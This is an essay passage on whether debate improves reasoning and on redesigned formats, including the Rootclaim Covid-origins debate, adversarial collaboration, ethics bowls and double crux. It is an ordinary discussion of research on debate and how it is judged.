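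Comparing debaters with other students at a single point in time can't show whether debating improves critical thinking or good critical thinkers choose to debate. Following students over time helps, but those who find debating hard may leave before the second test. Self-selection also affects a 13-year survey by Rogers and Rennels, which *What do we know about the world?* cites as proof that debaters show more understanding and cultural tolerance than students without debate training. Tolerant students may be more willing to take up an activity that involves listening to people who disagree with them.

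The Boston estimates come from pupils who chose to join a team, so they may also not apply to other pupils. One speaker at a Brookings (2020) event imagined debate as a regular part of history, English, science and even maths lessons, which would include pupils who wouldn't volunteer. A shy pupil required to debate might learn less, or might learn more because they would never have practised otherwise.

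The results of these studies also depend on what the test measures. Many studies of debaters have used the Watson-Glaser test, in which people read short passages and judge whether a conclusion follows or an argument is strong. Debaters practise similar tasks every week, so an improvement is believable. Boston's English test measures reading, and policy debaters read difficult articles for hours. A club that read the same articles without debating might produce the same gain, but the study did not include one for comparison.

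Neither kind of test measures whether people reach better conclusions about the questions they debate. People usually start with a preference when they decide about immigration or nuclear power, while the answers on a reading test don't threaten anyone's politics or team. Experienced tournament debaters were just as overconfident about their side's case as inexperienced ones.

People can become better at spotting bad arguments but worse at judging a question. Suppose a student favours a new tax and hears ten arguments for it, six of them flawed, and ten against it, four of them flawed. The sound arguments are six to four against the tax. Before training, the student finds half the flaws on each side. That leaves seven arguments for the tax and eight against, so the student correctly changes their mind. After training, the student finds all four flaws in the opposing arguments but still only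 three of the six on their own side. That leaves seven for and six against, so the student still supports the tax. They now find seven of the ten flaws instead of five, so they would score higher on a test of critical thinking.

Switching sides might prevent this by making people equally good at finding flaws in both cases, as the former British Parliamentary judge believes. Researchers could test this with a league that has more applicants than places and chooses its members by lottery. The other applicants could take an equally demanding research seminar, in which they looked for answers together. A year later, both groups would estimate the chances of political and economic events they had strong feelings about. Once the outcomes were known, the researchers would compare the accuracy of the two groups' estimates.

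## Formats redesigned to reward accuracy

MacAskill's anti-debates would change what judges give points for. Other reformers keep the contest but give it far more time and better judges, or replace the judge with an experiment. The most ambitious attempt to settle a factual question by debate was about the origin of Covid-19.

### The Rootclaim debate

The Israeli entrepreneur Saar Wilf founded Rootclaim, a website that uses Bayesian reasoning to estimate the probability of disputed claims. This method starts with how common each explanation is in general, then adjusts the odds for each piece of evidence. Rootclaim's *What is the source of COVID-19 (SARS-CoV-2)?* (2020) estimated an 89 percent chance that a laboratory had developed the virus and accidentally released it. Wilf offered to bet $100,000 on such conclusions, with judges choosing the winner after a debate.

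Peter Miller, a programmer with no debating experience, took the bet in defence of zoonosis, the view that the virus passed naturally from animals to people. The blogger Scott Alexander, who held the stakes for a fee of $1,000, tells the story in Astral Codex Ten's *Practically-A-Book Review*. Miller staked a large part of what he owned. He expected a fair-minded judge to side with him 80 percent of the time, so he put the chance of losing both judges at 4 percent. That figure is right only if the judges' mistakes were unrelated. If one bad performance would have lost him both, the risk was 20 percent.

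The format was meant to deal with several faults at once. There were three sessions, on the early cases, the virus's genes and how to combine the evidence. In each, both sides gave long opening arguments and then spent three hours answering questions from the judges and each other. They shared slides and answered the judges' written questions beforehand, which left less room for surprise claims. The two judges had scientific training, and each received $5,000 for about 100 hours of work, which included checking the debaters' claims. (British Parliamentary judges, by contrast, should set their specialist knowledge aside.) Each judge could choose zoonosis, lab leak or undecided, and a debater won the money only if both judges chose his side, according to beza1e1, in *Did Covid-19 come from a lab?*

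With that much time, the debaters could follow a single claim through several replies. Wilf's side mentioned a Mr Chen, who had no connection to the Wuhan market where Miller thought the outbreak began. Chen had reportedly fallen ill on December 8, three days before the first confirmed case there. Miller replied that Chen had gone into hospital that day with dental trouble and caught the virus on December 16. Wilf answered that this came from an anonymous interview, and that whoever infected Chen must have been ill before him anyway.

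Miller's main evidence was that the first five confirmed patients, and about half of the first 40, had links to the market, which sold wild animals. Wilf's two strong points were that Wuhan has a major coronavirus laboratory and that the virus has a furin cleavage site, which helps it infect human airways and was absent from its known close relatives. Alexander thought Miller never really explained away the coincidence of the outbreak starting in a city with such a laboratory.

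In February 2024 both judges chose zoonosis. Eric Stansifer, an applied mathematician, explained his decision in 30,000 words, and Will van Treuren, an entrepreneur trained in bacteriology and immunology, explained his in 10,000. Both included a Bayesian calculation, but neither relied on it. Stansifer doubted that the method suited the question. Van Treuren thought that such calculations make reasoning easier to inspect without making it more objective.

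A comparison in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate* gives some support to their doubts. These are the odds, rounded, that six people calculated from much the same evidence:

| Who | Odds |
|---|---|
| Wilf | 500 to 1 for a lab leak |
| Alexander | 16 to 1 for zoonosis |
| Daniel Filan, a viewer | 25 to 1 for zoonosis |
| Van Treuren | 300 to 1 for zoonosis |
| Stansifer | 1,300 to 1 for zoonosis |
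| Miller | 500 billion billion to 1 for zoonosis |

### What the loser objected to

Wilf paid but didn't change his mind. In *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results*, Wilf (2024) complains that his side lost because he had moderated his figures to allow for mistakes in his own reasoning and Miller had not. Wilf counted the furin site as 20-to-1 evidence for a lab leak, though he says he could have argued for a million to one. Miller counted the outbreak at the market as 10,000-to-1 evidence for zoonosis.

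Suppose these were the only two pieces of evidence and the explanations started out equally likely. A judge who accepted both figures would favour zoonosis by 500 to 1. If Wilf had used his higher figure, the same judge would favour a lab leak by 100 to 1. If Miller had also cautiously said 20 to 1, the judge would be undecided. So the answer can depend on how cautiously each debater estimates, which is a good reason to make both sides follow the same rule.

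It explains this verdict less well, since both judges say they reasoned mainly in other ways. Alexander also came to think he had been unfair to Miller, who gave his most absurd figure in reply to Wilf, after Wilf mentioned odds of 700 million to one during the debate.

Wilf also complained that Miller was too good. Miller seemed to remember every detail of every study and had slides ready for almost any challenge. In his closing argument, Wilf said that Miller probably knew more about the subject than anyone in the world. This differs from the usual complaint that debate rewards fluency, because someone who has read more of the evidence is also more likely to be right about it. Still, Wilf wants future debates to be mainly in writing, with more frequent comments from the judges. Alexander likes both changes but doubts that Wilf would have won with them.

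Rootclaim's current default rules start with a written debate in a shared document. Each side may add 10,000 words at first, and each later limit is 30 percent lower than the one before, so a debater can't add more than about 33,000 words in total, however many turns there are. This is a sensible defence against the Gish gallop. But under the same rules, judges are not supposed to check sources themselves, which removes a safeguard that the first debate had.

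The deepest disagreement was about the Wuhan market. Wilf (2024), in *COVID origins debate*, points out that when Covid-19 returned to places that had been free of it, the first cluster was often in a seafood market, although no wild animal was responsible, so an early cluster in Wuhan's market would be weak evidence of an animal source. Alexander replies that most of those outbreaks began with imported frozen food or with workers from infected places, and that in 2019 no other place was infected.

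### How far observers moved

Alexander's confidence in zoonosis rose from 50 to 90 percent. On Manifold, an online prediction market, traders initially gave Miller about a 30 percent chance of winning, and his odds improved as the videos came out. A separate market on whether the virus had leaked from a laboratory moved much less, from about 70 to 60 percent. Perhaps many of its traders hadn't watched the videos, or thought Miller was the better debater but still wrong.

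Later movements in the lab-leak market are hard to attribute to the debate. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Links For February 2026* (2026), the market stayed near 50 percent until the middle of 2025 and then fell to 27 percent. Some people also learned about the debate mainly from Alexander's review. The physicist Michael Weissman complains in *Open Letter to Scott Alexander* that devoted readers treat Alexander as the most reliable source on the subject.

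Experts still disagree publicly about the origin of Covid-19. Rasmussen argues in *Five Reasons Why It Still Wasn't a Lab Leak* that the evidence as a whole fits a market origin and no proposed version of a leak. Weissman (2026) attacks one of the main studies behind that view in *An Article in Science on Wet-Market Covid Origins is Unreliable*. Turley (2026), in *This is Going to Surprise Some People*, quotes Ashish Jha, who coordinated the Biden White House's Covid-19 response, as saying he now thinks a leak is more likely.

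The debate can't show that the format finds the truth, because its question has no agreed answer. Suppose that two judges each pick the true side 80 percent of the time and that their mistakes are unrelated. A unanimous verdict would then be right 94 percent of the time. If the judges always make the same mistakes, it would be right 80 percent of the time, and if they follow the better debater, only half the time. A single unanimous verdict is consistent with all three cases, so someone would have to hold many such debates to tell them apart, on questions whose answers arrive later, such as whether a disputed experiment will replicate.

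The case shows that two opponents can argue for about 15 hours, in detail and mostly in good faith, and leave a neutral viewer feeling much better informed without either opponent changing their mind. Rootclaim, one of the opponents, now puts the probability of a lab leak at 94 percent.

### Agreeing on the test beforehand

After the debate, Wilf and his colleague Yuri Deigin found it interesting that all the new evidence favoured their side. This evidence included a virus sample from Shanghai that seemed to be intermediate between two early strains. Miller replied that the sample might not be a true intermediate, and that zoonosis could explain it even if it was. Alexander concluded that people who already believe something will usually think later evidence supports it.

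Adversarial collaboration is meant to prevent this. Opponents design a test together and record, before they see the results, what each possible result would mean. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) sets out a procedure in which both sides name results that would change their minds at least a little, and a neutral arbiter keeps the record to guard against either side later misremembering its predictions.

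Ralph Hertwig and Daniel Kahneman disagreed about a question concerning a woman called Linda, whom a short description makes sound like a feminist. Many people say she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Hertwig thought people would stop making this mistake if researchers asked how many of 100 such women were in each group and worded the question unambiguously. Kahneman doubted it. With Barbara Mellers as arbiter, they agreed on the wordings and ran three experiments. People still made the mistake in some versions of the question, but the two men continued to explain the results differently.

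In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published a similar test of two theories of consciousness. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, and the front of the brain plays an important role. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how tightly a network is connected, and the back of the brain matters most. Supporters of both theories agreed on predictions before the team recorded the brain activity of 256 people looking at images.

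The workspace theory predicted a burst of activity at the front of the brain when an image disappeared, but the team generally didn't find one. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back would stay synchronised for as long as the image was visible, and they didn't. Other predictions of both theories succeeded, and neither camp gave up its theory. Christof Koch, a supporter of integrated information theory, did concede a bet at the 2023 event where the team presented its first results, but that didn't mean abandoning the theory. He had bet the philosopher David Chalmers 25 years earlier that scientists would find a clear signature of consciousness in the brain by 2023.

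Opponents have conceded more on a narrower question. In 2010, Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that day-to-day happiness stops rising above an income of about $75,000 a year, while Matthew Killingsworth found that it keeps rising. Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023) analysed Killingsworth's data together in *Income and Emotional Well-Being*. They found that happiness levelled off at about $100,000 among the unhappiest people and kept rising for everyone else. Kahneman accepted that his earlier questions had measured unhappiness better than happiness, and Killingsworth accepted that he had missed the levelling off. A judge who had to choose between their original findings would have picked an incomplete answer either way.

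Even when nobody concedes, outsiders learn which predictions failed, and the losing side can't quietly deny having made them. This is an advantage over debate, but only when a test is possible. Nobody can rerun the start of the pandemic, but Wilf and Miller could still have written down in 2024 how much certain discoveries would change their views, such as a furin cleavage site on a bat coronavirus, which scientists have since reported.

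### No assigned sides

Two other formats address the penalty for conceding a point. One is the ethics bowl, which Robert Ladenson, a philosopher in Chicago, started in the 1990s. Teams study a set of moral dilemmas in advance, decide what they think and explain it to judges. The other team comments, but it doesn't have to disagree. Neither team is assigned a side to defend, so either can admit a difficulty.

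The ethics bowl still has a winner, so teams have a reason to look thoughtful whether or not they are. It removes one obvious obstacle to honesty, but whether its participants reach better conclusions is an open question because, as in other tournaments, there are no agreed answers to check the results against.

Double crux has no judge. The Center for Applied Rationality, an American organisation that teaches reasoning, developed it for two people who want to resolve a disagreement. A crux is a belief that a person's conclusion depends on, so they would change the conclusion if they learned the belief was false. Suppose Ana wants her town to charge for parking and Ben doesn't. Ana would change her mind if most shoppers came by car, and Ben would change his if few came by car. They can check how many shoppers drive instead of arguing about fairness and freedom.

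The method works less well when an opinion rests on many small reasons, since no single fact would overturn it. It can also lead to a crux that nobody can check. Wilf and Alexander came close to a double crux in their exchange about the market. Wilf calculated that Alexander would put the probability of a lab leak at 94 percent if he gave the market cluster no weight. If Wilf accepted the cluster as 10,000-to-1 evidence, his own odds of 500 to 1 for a leak would become roughly 20 to 1 against. The point that mattered most to both of them was a judgment about how surprising a coincidence was, which they couldn't settle by counting anything.

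### Helpers, kings and fools

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt, in *Better debates*, would give debaters a lot of help. He describes his list of changes as untested "armchair speculation":

- Debaters meet several times, with breaks to look things up and reconsider.
- Each brings a second, who can find information or take over on certain points.
- Conversation flows freely, without fixed speeches.
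- Assistants check simple facts and keep a visible map of the argument.
- Facilitators point out dodged questions and words that the two sides use differently.
- Debaters try to state each other's views well enough to satisfy the people who hold them.
- Nobody votes for a winner, and the debaters try to build one picture that fits all the facts.

Several of these changes address faults that researchers have seen. A good facilitator might have stopped the dodging and ambiguity in OpenAI's physics debates. Free conversation is riskier. It would have let Eugenie Scott's biologists interrupt a creationist after each false claim, but it also lets a domineering speaker take most of the time. The last change turns debate into deliberation, so its success would not count in favour of debate. Benson-Tilsen sensibly suggests starting with concrete questions, such as whether to take a particular food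 supplement, before trying politics.

Nathan Young, who organises debates at conferences, suspects that debaters avoid admitting mistakes because they worry about how they look, so he has tried to move status away from them. At one conference he gave each debater blocks of time to control the discussion. He thought the results were acceptable but not great. The discussions took a long time to reach the main disagreement, and one pair didn't much want a moderator.

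He then staged ten-minute debates as a royal court, with a king or queen who chose the topic, two knights who argued and a fool who asked questions. The knights seemed less defensive than people in other quick debates. In another session, about the future of the Democratic Party, the whole discussion served one respected questioner, Oliver Habryka, who decided who spoke and when to move on. Young considered this a success and now thinks the choice of questioner matters most.

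Young judged his own events by how well they seemed to go, and the topics and speakers changed along with the rules. A playful costume drama may also make people relax because nothing is at stake. His trials are a good source of ideas, but they can't show that anyone left with more accurate beliefs.

### Doubts about fixing debate

Alexander enjoyed the Rootclaim debate and wants more like it, but his post *Your attempt to solve debate will not work* is sceptical about apps meant to make online arguments more productive. Part of the problem is that the apps need users who want to argue on the internet but are also looking for a better way to do it. He allows that the apps might help people who find it hard to keep a whole argument in their heads.

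One commenter on Astral Codex Ten said that people who really want to resolve a disagreement already write down pros and cons and do the calculations, so the obstacle isn't a lack of software. Another thought that people who see a long argument for a strange conclusion will assume it contains a mistake, and that a diagram with even more steps won't help. That suspicion is often reasonable, as the problem of obfuscated arguments shows.

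A former employee of Braver Angels, an American group that brings political opponents together, defended shared notes because they let both people see how large the disagreement is, so either can concede one point without seeming to lose the whole argument. The same person said the group never agreed on whether it wanted opponents to like each other or to find the truth, and those aims call for different rules.

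A more radical suspicion is that debates aren't for finding the truth. If people attend mainly to watch a contest for status, they will have little interest in a format that removes that contest. This would explain why redesigned debates remain rare while one-against-twenty videos attract millions of viewers. It doesn't explain why Miller, an unknown, risked much of his savings in a debate for a $100,000 prize, partly out of annoyance that nobody had a financial reason to defend zoonosis. But most debating societies can't offer a prize that large.

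Public challenges also have critics. Offit (2025), in *RFK, Jr.’s cronies offered global vaccine expert Dr. Paul Offit $1 million*, says he refused to debate vaccine safety because nothing either side said would change the facts. Science-Based Medicine still advises scientists to decline most such invitations, though less firmly than before. Rootclaim argues that an open bet helps onlookers see which side is more confident. But by Miller's own estimates, his bet had an expected profit of about $60,000 before costs, and most people in his position would still have refused because they couldn't afford to lose. An unanswered challenge may therefore reflect only the challenger's wealth, rather than greater confidence.

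Alexander replies that silence doesn't always keep a theory obscure, since a poll found that 66 percent of Americans believed in a lab leak and only 16 percent in a natural origin. He adds that good judges were available because many intelligent people were undecided about Covid-19's origin, but anyone still undecided about whether the earth is flat would be a poor judge of that debate. So the Rootclaim format is least suitable for questions like this one, where false balance does the most harm.

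### Which changes have evidence

Constructive controversy, in which students argue both sides and then agree on a report, has the best evidence of any redesigned format because researchers have compared it directly with debate, though only a few times. Published cases of adversarial collaboration show that opponents can agree on a test and that some will concede part of their position, but not how often either happens or whether the same people would have learned as much working separately. The Rootclaim case, a long debate before paid expert judges, is good evidence that viewers of such debates change their minds, but it tells us almost nothing about whether they become more accurate.

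Ethics bowls, double crux, facilitators and royal courts plausibly reward accuracy, but this hasn't been established. Some of them are easy enough to try anyway. A town council could appoint someone to write the main claims on a whiteboard and mark the unanswered questions, and would lose very little if it didn't help. Paying two scientists to spend 100 hours each judging a debate is harder to justify until somebody has tested such judges on questions with known answers.
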